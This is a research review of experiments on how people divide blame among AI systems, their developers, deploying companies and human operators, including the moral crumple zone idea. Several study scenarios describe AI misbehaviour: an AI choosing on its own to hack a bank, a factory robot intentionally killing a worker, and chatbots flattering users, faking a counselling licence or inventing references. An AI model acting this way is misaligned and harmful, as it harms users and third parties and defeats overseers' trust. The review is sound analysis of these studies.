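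Kneer and Stuart think people start to blame a robot because it has theory of mind. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the intermediate robot also had the concepts of pollution and health and could use language. A robot without a concept of human health cannot know that it is endangering anyone's health, even if it understands what people think. To separate the effect of theory of mind from the effect of these concepts, they would need to test a robot that understood pollution and illness but not what people were thinking.

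Participants blamed Shill & Co., the farming firm that deployed the robot, slightly less when the robot was more capable, although this result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart take it as a sign that people move blame from a company to a sufficiently sophisticated machine. The firm could also have deserved more blame for using the simple robot, because it was careless to let a machine with no concept of human health choose fertiliser. Participants did think it more wrong of the firm to put the simple robot in charge.

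In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, but the difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't. In the experiment with the three robots, whether anyone was harmed made no significant difference to the robot's blame. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there is real damage, people look for a human who can answer for it. If the effect is real, an AI would be a poor scapegoat in the most serious cases.

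### An AI with a name and hobbies

Joo instead gave the AI a personality. Joo's three studies also covered the programmer, the company and the government, so they provide more direct evidence on whether a company can shift blame to its AI. Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when few participants would have had a long conversation with an AI.

For the first study, Joo wrote five stories based on real incidents, and each of 180 participants read three. In one, a photo app's AI, called Mia, labelled pictures of a user's African American friends as gorillas. In the others, an AI showed violent videos to children, discriminated against disabled people, put high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Participants rated the AI's perceived agency and experience, then divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the four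 parties. The study did not vary how the AI was presented.

On average, they gave 40.5% to the programmer, 34.8% to the company, 16.9% to the government and 7.8% to the AI. They saw little mind in the AI, with average scores of 2.5 out of 7 for agency and 1.6 for experience. But those who saw more of a mind in it gave it a larger share, about 3.8 percentage points more for each extra point on the scale, and gave the company about 3 percentage points less. The programmer's and the government's shares did not change significantly.

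This is only a correlation. People who see a mind in a photo app may differ from other people in many ways, including their opinions of technology companies. The company's smaller share may also result from the fixed-sum format.

The second study, in which some participants read about Tay, dealt with both problems. Joo randomly assigned 163 participants to a plain or a humanised AI and asked for separate ratings of fault. The stories were about the vaccines and the censored news. Because of a technical error, some participants read one story and others two.

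| Party | Fault, plain AI (1–7) | Fault, humanised AI (1–7) | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | +0.67 | 0.02 |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | +0.35 | 0.09 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | +0.41 | 0.08 |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | +0.21 | 0.60 |

Participants blamed the humanised AI more, but they did not blame anyone else less. If anything, they blamed the company and the programmer a little more, though these increases could easily be due to chance. Perhaps participants thought it was irresponsible to give a vaccine algorithm personal details such as a dog and a favourite film.

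Tay was also the name of a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2016 for posting racist messages, and some participants may have remembered it. That bad reputation probably does not explain the result, because Joo found that participants reported liking, trusting and feeling threatened by the AI about as much with the personality as without it.

Only the AI did anything in these stories, which Joo saw as another weakness, so the third study gave the humans something to do. A company called Videy planned and funded an AI that screened videos for children. A programmer named Hana built it, and the AI and a management team made the final decisions about which videos were safe. A mother then found her three-year-old repeatedly watching a clip in which an escalator crushed a woman. In the humanised version, the AI was called Tony and described as "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar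 and could make intentional decisions.

### How much the company's share had to fall

In the third study, Joo again measured blame as shares of 100 percent. The AI's share rose from 5.8% to 10.2%, and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Joo reads this as a sign that people may use an AI as a scapegoat.

The AI's extra 4.4 points had to come from the four human parties, whose combined share was 94.18% when the AI was plain and 89.80% when it was Tony. If participants had reduced each human party's share in proportion, each would have kept about 95% of its earlier share. The last column of the table shows what the result would have been.

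| Party | Share, plain AI (%) | Share, humanised AI (%) | Actual change | Change if all had shrunk in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.82 | 10.20 | +4.38 | +4.38 |
| AI management team | 31.02 | 30.14 | −0.88 | −1.44 |
| Programmer | 22.54 | 25.37 | +2.83 | −1.05 |
| Company | 29.46 | 23.20 | −6.26 | −1.37 |
| Government | 11.16 | 11.10 | −0.06 | −0.52 |

The company's share of the blame would have fallen by 1.4 points even if no one had viewed the company more favorably. It fell by 6.3 points, more than the AI's share rose. The share of the programmer, Hana, rose by 2.8 points, so if the company did escape some blame, part of it may have shifted to her.

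The fixed total therefore does not explain the whole drop, but chance might explain the rest. Only 101 people took part, about 50 in each group, and their answers varied widely. Based on a rough calculation from Joo's figures, the true change in the company's share could be anywhere from a fall of 13 or 14 points to a rise of about 1 point.

Joo's statistical tests also make the results look firmer than they are. The tests were one-tailed, meaning that they counted only changes in the expected direction, and gave p-values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company. The usual two-tailed tests would roughly double these to 0.08 and 0.09, so neither result would be significant. A one-tailed test is reasonable for the AI, because Joo had predicted that its share of the blame would rise. It is harder to justify for the company, because Joo had predicted that some human party would benefit but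 not which one, although the first study did point to the company.

The answer format can mislead. In the second study, the average ratings for the company, the programmer and the government all went up, but if we turn the ratings into shares, their shares fall. The company's share falls from 30.0% to 29.6%, while the AI's rises from 12.6% to 14.8%.

Joo suggests instead that people find it harder to tell the parties' roles apart when they rate each one separately, and urges caution because the results depend so much on the format. That explanation is possible, but the third study changed more than the format. It also used a different story and described the roles in more detail. A researcher could test the effect of the format by giving the Tony story to a few hundred people and randomly assigning them either to divide the blame into shares or to rate each party separately.

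Even when it was called Tony, the AI got a smaller share of the blame than any other party, and less than half the company's share. Joo thinks companies may escape blame more easily than programmers because they are large and opaque, while a programmer has clearly worked on the AI. This explanation would be worth investigating if the effect on companies turned out to be real.

### A factory robot that kills on purpose

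In *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) tested whether people blame the humans less when an AI does harm intentionally. Across three experiments, 613 Americans read about George, an intelligent robot in a car-parts factory, and Lucy, who maintained the machines. In the first experiment, George crushed Lucy's head, killing her. In the second, George cut her badly enough that she needed stitches or a short rest. In the third, nobody was hurt, but George ignored Lucy's commands and cost the company about a fifth of its quarterly profit.

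Some participants read that George had malfunctioned, while others read that it had learned it could work faster without Lucy and had acted intentionally. Participants rated the AI, the company that used it and the team that developed it on separate scales. The scores below range from 1 to 7 and combine answers to questions about blame, moral condemnation and punishment.

| What George did | AI: accident | AI: on purpose | Company: accident | Company: on purpose | Developers: accident | Developers: on purpose |
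|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed Lucy | 2.93 | 4.35 | 5.52 | 5.33 | 5.94 | 6.13 |
| Injured Lucy | 2.00 | 4.30 | 4.32 | 4.80 | 4.86 | 5.39 |
| Lost the company money | 2.37 | 3.57 | 3.98 | 4.57 | 4.56 | 5.46 |

Participants always blamed the developers most, then the company, then the AI. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba think this may be because developers are closer to the product and seem better able to prevent such a disaster. In Joo's first two studies, participants also blamed the programmer more than the company, although the company in those stories had developed the AI, whereas the one in Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's story had only deployed it.

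When Lucy died, participants did not blame the humans significantly more or less if George had meant to kill her. When the harm was less serious, they blamed both the company and the developers more if George had acted on purpose. A company looking for a scapegoat would want the opposite. The result makes sense, since a robot that decides to injure someone has a more alarming design flaw than one that breaks down.

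Participants who blamed George more did not tend to blame the humans less. In the first experiment, blame for the AI had almost no correlation with blame for the company (0.04) or the developers (0.02). In the third, both correlations were 0.29, so participants who blamed George more also tended to blame the humans more. Some people give high ratings to everyone, which could mask a small trade-off. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people divide a fixed amount of blame.

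Meier and colleagues did find a trade-off, but in their stories a human and a machine were each doing a job that went wrong, so participants may have been deciding which of the two caused the harm. A company that builds or deploys a robot can be at fault for the robot's decision, so it is less obvious why blaming the robot should clear the company.

### Thinking or feeling

Sullivan and Fosso Wamba also tried to find out which part of a seeming mind makes people blame an AI. In the first two experiments, participants who read that George acted on purpose rated it higher on both agency and experience. The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, and found that experience accounted for part of the extra blame and agency for none of it. They argue that people expect a moral agent to be capable of empathy.

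Studies disagree about whether perceived agency or perceived experience matters more. In Dawtry and Callan's work on factory accidents, agency explained about half of the extra blame for robots and experience explained none. Kneer and Stuart's participants did not blame a robot more when it had quasi-emotions. In Joo's first study, both agency and experience predicted a larger share of blame for the AI, but experience predicted it more strongly.

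Some of this disagreement probably comes from the questions the studies asked. To measure agency, Sullivan and Fosso Wamba asked how well George could remember, recognise people, reason and communicate. None of these questions was about planning or intending, which Joo asked about. Participants had already read that George could learn and recognise faces and voices, and they gave it about 5 out of 7 for agency even when it malfunctioned. The experience questions covered being conscious and having a personality, as well as feelings such as anger and pleasure. The answers to these may reflect a general impression that George was like a person.

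Another problem with the story of Lucy's death is that only participants given the intentional version read that it was unclear whether George felt remorse. This may have prompted them to think about George's feelings. But the second experiment left this sentence out and gave the same result, so the sentence cannot be the whole explanation.

It is too early to say whether an AI's perceived ability to think or to feel matters more to blame. On the *mens rea* account of blame, thinking should matter more, because an agent can knowingly take a risk without feeling anything. If people also require feelings, a system that plans very well but seems cold may get less blame than a less capable companion app that seems to care about its users.

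### How much a seeming mind explains

People hold some AIs more responsible than others for reasons that have little to do with the AIs' perceived minds. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate real AI systems, animals, people and objects from 0 to 100 on agency, experience and moral agency. The moral agency score combined how wrong it would be for something to harm a person with how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

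Participants thought that ChatGPT could feel about as much pleasure and pain as a rock, but they gave it about the same moral agency as a cat. Of the AIs, they rated a Tesla self-driving car highest for moral agency, at 55, close to a chimpanzee's score, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner lowest, at 23. Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AIs for mental agency but near the bottom for moral agency.

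An AI that participants rated 10 points higher for agency scored about 3 points higher for moral agency, and 10 extra points for experience had a similar effect. But the two dimensions together explained only 11% of the variation in moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the harm an AI could do also matters. A self-driving car can kill someone, while Cicero, which plays a board game, can at worst betray another player. However, participants rated these systems in general, not after an accident.

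Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and came to a similar view, concluding that people see machines as having "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency. Humanlike behaviour tends to increase it, but so can the machine's appearance, the observer's age and culture, and the setting, such as a military one. Researchers have only recently developed a direct measure of whether people see a machine as a moral agent, so the reviewers often had to infer this from whether people blamed it. This makes their review less useful for deciding whether blame depends on seeing a moral agent.

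Average blame scores can also hide people who refuse to blame a machine at all. Stuart and Kneer report that in several experiments by Malle and colleagues, about 60 to 70% of participants felt comfortable blaming an artificial agent. An average of 3 out of 7 may therefore combine answers from people who think the question makes no sense and people who blame the AI quite heavily.

In some recent studies, seeing a mind in the AI did not explain how people assigned blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors who saw AI as more humanlike assigned it hardly any more or less fault. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) ruled out mind attribution as the reason people hold a human more responsible when the human's teammate is an AI.

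### Which comes first

In most of these studies, people who saw more of a mind in an AI also blamed it more. Seeing a mind in an AI may lead people to blame it. But people who already blame an AI might also start to see a mind in it, perhaps because it feels odd to condemn a thing that cannot think. Alicke's theory of blame would predict this second effect.

The experiments by Joo and by Kneer and Stuart are good evidence that describing an AI as having a mind can cause people to blame it more, since the descriptions were randomly assigned and nothing else about the harm changed. The experiments are weaker evidence that people blame the AI *because* they see a mind in it. For example, Joo told participants that Tony could make intentional decisions, which might have made the AI seem more autonomous as well as more humanlike.

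There is also some evidence that events can change how much of a mind people see in an AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites research in which people saw more of a mind in a robot after imagining others treating it kindly. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) found that people credited a robot with more agency when it seemed to fail from lack of effort than when it seemed to fail from lack of ability. They also held it more responsible, though this effect was smaller. In the experiment where George injured Lucy, George's experience score rose from 1.9 to 2.8 if it had acted on purpose, even though participants read nothing about its feelings.

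Blame itself probably did not cause this rise. When George's disobedience only cost the company money, participants still blamed it 1.2 points more on the seven-point scale for acting on purpose, but its scores for agency and experience did not rise significantly. If blame made people see a mind, those scores should have risen here too. Participants may have inferred feelings from the attack on Lucy because an intentional attack suggests anger or malice, which ignoring a command does not.

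Two other results count more directly against the idea that blame leads people to see minds, because they go in the opposite direction. Swiderska and Kuester, in *Robots As Malevolent Agents*, found that people consistently saw less of a mind in harmful robots than in benevolent ones. They compare this to dehumanisation, in which people see someone who behaves cruelly as less than fully human. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, participants were less willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution than that the human did, but only when people had fallen ill.

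Seeing a mind in an AI probably leads people to blame it more, especially if they think it understood the harm it might do. Blaming an AI may also lead people to see more of a mind in it, but nobody has shown this clearly. Most researchers asked about the AI's mind only after participants had read about the harm, which makes it hard to tell the two effects apart. A better experiment would ask half of the participants about the AI's mind before they learn that anything has gone wrong. If these early answers predicted blame as well as the late ones did, the effect of blame on people's answers could not explain the link.

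## How visible the company and its developers are

The stories in Carro and Lagnado's first three studies described what Brown and the AI each did, but never mentioned who had built the AI. The questions did not mention a developer either, so participants had little opportunity to blame one.

Corporate visibility is the extent to which an account of a harm names the company and describes what it did or failed to do. If a news report mentions only that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, the company is almost invisible. It is more visible if the report names it, and even more so if the report adds that the company had seen similar advice in testing and released the chatbot anyway. Describing the company's conduct helps readers judge whether it should and could have prevented the harm. In the Path Model, blame for accidents depends on those two judgments.

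A company's visibility is different from both its control over the AI system and its wealth. A report of an error by Microsoft's Bing chatbot might name only Microsoft, even if the fault lay in the OpenAI model behind it. A rich company is worth suing because it can pay, but its wealth is not evidence that it did anything wrong.

### A developer in the bank story

In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to two versions of the bank story. In the first, Brown ordered the AI to hack the bank. The developer had found in safety testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but had released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the second, Brown asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, and the AI decided to hack the bank. The developer had not tested the AI properly, and experts thought it could have anticipated the failure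 with better tests.

The analysis covered 159 people, who rated each party separately on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares their blame ratings with those from the second study, which included no developer.

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, no developer | 87 | 47 | – |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
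| User asks for money, no developer | 50 | 74 | – |
| User asks for money, developer did not test properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, and significantly more than they blamed the AI. When the AI chose the hack itself, its blame rating was 19 points higher, and the developer's was 4 points higher, which was not a significant change. If blaming an AI reduced the blame on its developer, the developer's rating should have been lower in that version. This comparison does not isolate that effect, because the developer's own failing also differed between the versions.

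Participants blamed the developer about equally whether or not it had known about the danger, although they thought it better able to foresee the losses when it had seen the test results than when it had not tested properly (81 versus 62). Perhaps they thought that a company that skimps on safety tests has chosen not to know. The malicious user in the first version may also have made the developer look less bad by comparison.

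Carro and Lagnado conclude, on thin evidence, that adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but not those of the AI. When Brown, the user, ordered the hack, people blamed him just as much with a developer in the story as without one. When he asked only for money, adding the developer lowered his blame from 50 to 36, which is barely significant (p = 0.044), and the AI's from 74 to 68, which is not significant. The two drops do not differ significantly, so the study cannot show that a developer's presence affects blame for the user but not for the AI.

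The second study is also a questionable baseline, because all its stories mentioned that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, and the fourth study left this out. The first study is a better comparison. Its story had no campaign either and is otherwise the same up to the point where the developer comes in. Participants in the first study gave Brown a blame score of 45 and the AI 78. In the fourth study, Brown's score was 9 points lower and the AI's was 10 points lower. By a rough calculation, Brown's drop could easily be due to chance and the AI's is borderline significant. Participants in the fourth study were also about nine years older on average than those in the first.

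On the other hand, the new story gave participants an extra reason to blame Brown, since he had gone shopping instead of watching the AI. They still blamed him less, so the developer's presence may have reduced his blame by more than the measured drop.

### Splitting the AI in two

In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado left the developer out again and described the AI as two parts. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. When Brown asked only for money, participants gave the language model a blame score of 70 and the tool 79. Brown scored 28, compared with 50 in the second study and 45 in the first. When he ordered the hack, splitting the AI made no significant difference, and he scored 93.

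Splitting the AI therefore lowered Brown's blame more than adding a careless developer did, although he made the same request and no other person or company was added to the story. His lower score in the fourth study may have had little to do with the developer's carelessness. Participants may blame a minor party less whenever they have more parties to consider, even when they rate each party on a separate scale and could leave the minor party's rating unchanged.

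Carro and Lagnado compare this to research on redundant causes, which finds that observers hold each person less responsible when several people each do enough to cause an outcome alone. The comparison is imperfect because the hack needed both the plan and the tool. As a simpler explanation, describing the AI in more detail may have made Brown's vague request seem further from the crime.

Companies often describe their products as a model connected to various tools, sometimes supplied by other firms. The fifth study gives some reason to think that this description would help the user. The study did not cover the developer, so it does not show whether the company would also benefit.

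### When the human does less

McManus and colleagues compared human drivers and soldiers with autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. Participants blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more as the driver or soldier became less involved, and also when the driver or soldier did not know about the programming that had led to the harm.

Participants in McManus and colleagues' studies assigned extra blame to manufacturers whether they rated how much blame each party deserved or divided up a total. In Joo's experiments, by contrast, the company's share fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total. The extra blame in McManus and colleagues' studies cannot be a product of dividing a total, since it also appeared in the ratings.

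Their participants may have assigned blame based on control more than visibility. The manufacturer of a self-driving car decides how the car will behave in traffic, while the manufacturer of an ordinary car leaves that to the driver. It makes sense to blame a manufacturer more for a crash if it has taken over the driver's job. So automation does not necessarily reduce the blame on a company, even if it gives people a machine to blame. It may reduce the blame on the car's owner instead.

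Asking participants how much blame the manufacturer deserves reminds them that there is a manufacturer. Someone who reads a short news item about a crash gets no such reminder and may never think about the company. Experiments that give participants a fixed list of parties to blame are therefore likely to overstate how readily people blame companies that the news hardly mentions in real incidents.

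### Does blame for the AI come at the company's expense?

*The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility* (Mello et al., 2026) reports two studies. In the first, 309 people talked to a chatbot that used either more or less humanlike language, and they trusted the more humanlike version more. In the second, 430 people read six descriptions of an AI home assistant that did some good things and some bad ones. The assistant was highly humanlike, slightly humanlike or not humanlike at all, and participants rated how responsible several parties were, including its creators.

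Participants blamed the assistant more when it was more humanlike. Those who held the assistant more responsible held the company less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68. Mello and colleagues call this displacement and argue that it gives companies a perverse incentive to make assistants humanlike, because doing so both wins users' trust and deflects blame from the company.

A correlation of −0.68 is large, and it means that people who gave the AI a high score tended to give the company a low one. But it cannot establish that anyone moved blame from one to the other. Some participants may think of any AI as a tool whose maker is responsible for everything it does, while others think of it as something like an employee. These two groups would produce a negative correlation even if nobody's view of the company depended on how humanlike the assistant was.

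The meaning of the −0.68 correlation also depends on the answer format. Mello and colleagues describe the answers as ratings, which suggests separate scales, but people also use the word loosely for shares. If participants divided a fixed total among *k* parties, −0.68 would be unremarkable. When the shares all vary by the same amount and are equally correlated with one another, the correlation between any two is −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.5 for three parties and −0.33 for four. The correlation between the AI's and the company's shares can be much stronger if participants disagree mainly about those two and give everyone else about the same, and it is −1 if the others' shares never change.

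If the ratings were separate, the result would be striking and quite different from what Sullivan and Fosso Wamba found. In their factory stories, blame for the robot was either uncorrelated or positively correlated with blame for the humans. The six descriptions of the home assistant included good deeds as well as bad ones, which may explain some of the difference, since people might divide credit differently from blame. Meier and colleagues did find a trade-off, but it was between a human and a machine working side by side.

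Because people were randomly assigned to read about either the humanlike assistant or the plain one, comparing the two groups shows whether the humanlike design displaced responsibility from the company. Joo made this comparison with separate ratings, and the company's rating was slightly higher in the humanlike group.

### Manipulation that users do not notice

A company's part in a harm can be hard to see even when everyone knows its name. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied chatbot answers that manipulate users, for example by flattering them or steering them towards a brand. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant saw eleven pairs of answers, with one manipulative and one neutral answer in each pair, and discussed who was responsible for the manipulation.

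In one scenario, the chatbot claimed to be a licensed mental health counsellor. Most participants saw through this, and 22 of them held the company responsible, while eight blamed the model and two the user. In another, the chatbot produced academic references that looked authoritative but were probably invented, and 13 participants held the model responsible and 11 the company. When the chatbot gave a user an inflated estimate of their IQ, six participants held the user responsible, and one of them complained that users "just blindly trust" the model.

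Shi and colleagues conclude that people who noticed a chatbot's manipulation and found it deceptive often attributed it to the company's design choices. People who missed it, or thought it was normal for a chatbot, more often held the model or the user responsible. They contrast this with manipulative websites, where earlier research found that users overwhelmingly blame the company. A hidden "unsubscribe" button is clearly somebody's decision, whereas a chatbot's flattery could be either a decision to keep people talking or an unplanned result of training the model on answers that people liked.

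The conclusion is plausible, but the interviews are not strong evidence for it. Shi and colleagues counted participants as having recognised a pattern if they found the answer manipulative and could explain why. Calling an answer manipulative already implies that somebody is manipulating, so it is not surprising that these participants pointed to the company. The scenarios also differ in ways unrelated to whether participants noticed the pattern. Invented references look like a malfunction, while a fake counselling licence looks more like a product decision. The number of people who noticed the flattery is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 17 in one place and implies 25 in another.

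Several participants thought that disclaimers, such as a warning that the AI can make mistakes, made responsibility less clear. One said that the disclaimer put the company "in a grey area". So a company can reduce its blame by drawing attention to itself, if people learn that it warned them. The developer in the bank story similarly pointed out that users were expected to watch the AI continuously.

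### "The AI decided"

Many commentators worry that ordinary descriptions of AI hide the company behind it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that responsibility looks more ambiguous when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives the example of people blaming a crash on a self-driving car's poor judgement when its developers, manufacturer or operators are responsible.

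Wording can affect blame when people cause accidents. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about a woman who set fire to a tablecloth. Participants blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, if they read that she "toppled the candle" rather than that "the candle toppled". Another team later replicated the result.

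Petersen and Almor tested whether the same thing happens with AI. They gave 122 students a story about Dr. A.I., a language model made by a company called Health A.I. It recommended a dangerous cold cure that put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. attracted public attention, tried to give good advice based on "what it knew", and made an error. In the instrument version, the company attracted the attention, the advice drew on "the company's data", and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

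| Party | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72 | 69 |
| AI | 50 | 49 |
| Patients | 43 | 42 |

The average ratings were almost the same in the two versions, though the company's rating was slightly higher when the AI was the agent. Petersen and Almor give these averages little weight because many answers clustered at 0, 50 or 100. They rely instead on statistical models that include each participant's experience with AI. They conclude from these models that the agent wording made inexperienced participants hold the AI more responsible and made participants in general hold the company less responsible.

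The conclusion about the company is doubtful. In both the model for the AI and the model for the company, the effect of the wording is negative and its interaction with experience is positive. If Petersen and Almor coded the two versions the same way in both models, these signs should mean the same thing in both. The least experienced participants would then have held the company *more* responsible when they read the agent version, and only the more experienced ones would have held it less responsible. This reading would also fit the averages better.

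The story may have hidden any effect on ratings of the company. Both versions ended with the patients' families preparing a large lawsuit against Health A.I., so every participant read whom the families held responsible. The product and the company also had very similar names, and Petersen and Almor did not exclude participants who confused the two, so some people may have rated the AI when they meant to rate the company.

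Petersen's dissertation, *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing* (2025), adds a little more evidence that wording affects how people judge the AI. Petersen reports that describing an AI as an agent can make people hold it more responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Petersen also repeats the claim that this wording makes people hold the company less responsible, but the judgement task behind that claim resembles the Dr. A.I. experiment closely enough that it may not be independent evidence.

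The Dr. A.I. experiment comes closest to testing visibility, because it varied how prominent the company was without changing what the company had done. But it also changed how humanlike the AI seemed. The other experiments described here didn't vary visibility alone either. Carro and Lagnado added misconduct along with the developer, McManus and colleagues varied the human's involvement, and Mello and colleagues varied how human the AI seemed.

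Some of this confusion is unavoidable, because a report that a company ignored its safety tests both makes the company more visible and gives people a good reason to blame it. A researcher could still vary details that affect visibility without adding evidence of fault, such as whether the story names the company, or whether it mentions the safety tests in the headline or the last paragraph. Asking participants an open question about who was to blame would work better than giving them a list of candidates, because a list would make the company visible to everyone.

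### An apology from a chatbot

A statement can also name a company without saying what the company did. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* describes an apology from xAI's chatbot, Grok, for generating images that may have broken US law on child sexual abuse material. The apology, signed "Sincerely, Grok", called this "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter.

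xAI had not issued this as a statement. A user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology", and it produced one. As Tech Policy Press points out, Grok cannot investigate anything, so the text contained no real information about how the images came about. Parker Molloy, a writer who collected headlines about the episode, called this way of describing AI "a gift to tech companies".

An apology in the chatbot's name may well benefit the company, but the bank study suggests that it does so differently from how critics usually describe. Participants blamed the AI a good deal, but they blamed the developer more once they knew what it had done. The apology may therefore help a company mainly by replacing an account of its conduct. Someone who reads only the apology does not learn what tests xAI ran, what it knew about the risk or who approved the release.

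News coverage can also supply that information while treating the chatbot as the culprit. Carro and Lagnado mention Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after telling ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. His family blames the chatbot, but the lawsuit is against OpenAI. The Guardian's headline stated that ChatGPT had encouraged those thoughts and added that, according to the family's lawyer, OpenAI knew the chatbot was broken. If readers respond as the participants in the bank study did, the lawyer's allegation would lead them to blame OpenAI, and describing ChatGPT as the culprit would do little to prevent that.

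## When blame falls on the nearest person

Many AI systems have a human operator, such as a driver, a pilot or a loan officer. News reports of an accident usually mention this person at once, while it can take months to find out what the designers did. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that operators often take the blame for the failures of systems they had little control over. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame similarly protects the technology's reputation.

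### Pilots and autopilots

Elish drew the idea partly from the history of flying. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, found newspapers praising automatic stabilisers as early as 1914. In 1947, an American military plane flew from Newfoundland to England entirely under automatic control, while most of the crew played cards or read. Engineers automated more and more of the flying to remove human error, but pilots still took the blame for crashes. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation, and American courts have consistently upheld it.

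In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose, probably in panic, although pilots recover from a stall by lowering it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

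The official French report described problems with the aircraft's feedback and the pilots' training as well as the pilots' mistakes, but American news outlets concentrated on the mistakes. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the sensor problem and started replacing the part, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots makes this outcome likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certification does not account for how bad people are at taking over suddenly from a machine, so once the autopilot has met its standard, any failure officially counts as the pilot's.

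A nearby person is also easier to film. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road with her bike in Tempe, Arizona. Television channels repeatedly showed footage of the safety driver looking down just before the crash, and the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking was also switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. A grand jury later indicted the driver for negligent homicide, according to Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*.

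The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the New York Times put "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident in which an operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

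Elish chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so they show that it exists but not how common it is. The operators also made real mistakes, such as the Air France pilots stalling the plane, which makes it hard to judge how much blame would have been fair. An experimenter can avoid this problem by having a human and a machine make the same mistake.

### When the driver and the car both fail

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) used stories about cars with two drivers, one in charge and the other ready to step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Almost 5,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. They read that the car had killed a pedestrian, then rated each driver on separate scales from 0 to 100. To judge the machine, they rated either the car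 or the company that designed it.

In some stories, the first driver was steering safely until the second took over and swerved into the pedestrian. In the first study, participants gave the driver who swerved about 64 points more blame than the other driver, and it made no reliable difference whether the driver who swerved was a human or a machine. Meier and colleagues likewise found that people blame whoever broke a norm.

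In other stories, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both were at fault. Participants then blamed the human more, but the gap varied a lot.

| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short stories | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Dilemmas between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
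| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The fourth study repeated with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap came from a drop in the machine's blame. In the first study, a machine driver's blame score was 68 when the backup was also a machine, but 57 when the backup was a human. Both cars had two drivers, so the drop wasn't just due to having someone else to blame. The human got more blame whether they were the main driver or the backup, so people weren't simply blaming whoever had the last chance to prevent the crash.

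Elish describes an operator who absorbs the machine's blame. In Awad and Levine's result, the machine lost blame, but the human did not clearly gain any. The practical effect may still be similar if a court or newspaper is looking for the party most at fault.

Awad and Levine worry that juries will let car manufacturers off too lightly. Their largest and most representative study supports this only weakly, because the gap it found, though statistically significant, was only 2.6 points out of 100. The fourth and fifth studies used the same design, and their results differ by too much to be chance. The human may therefore be much less disadvantaged among the general public than the earlier studies suggest.

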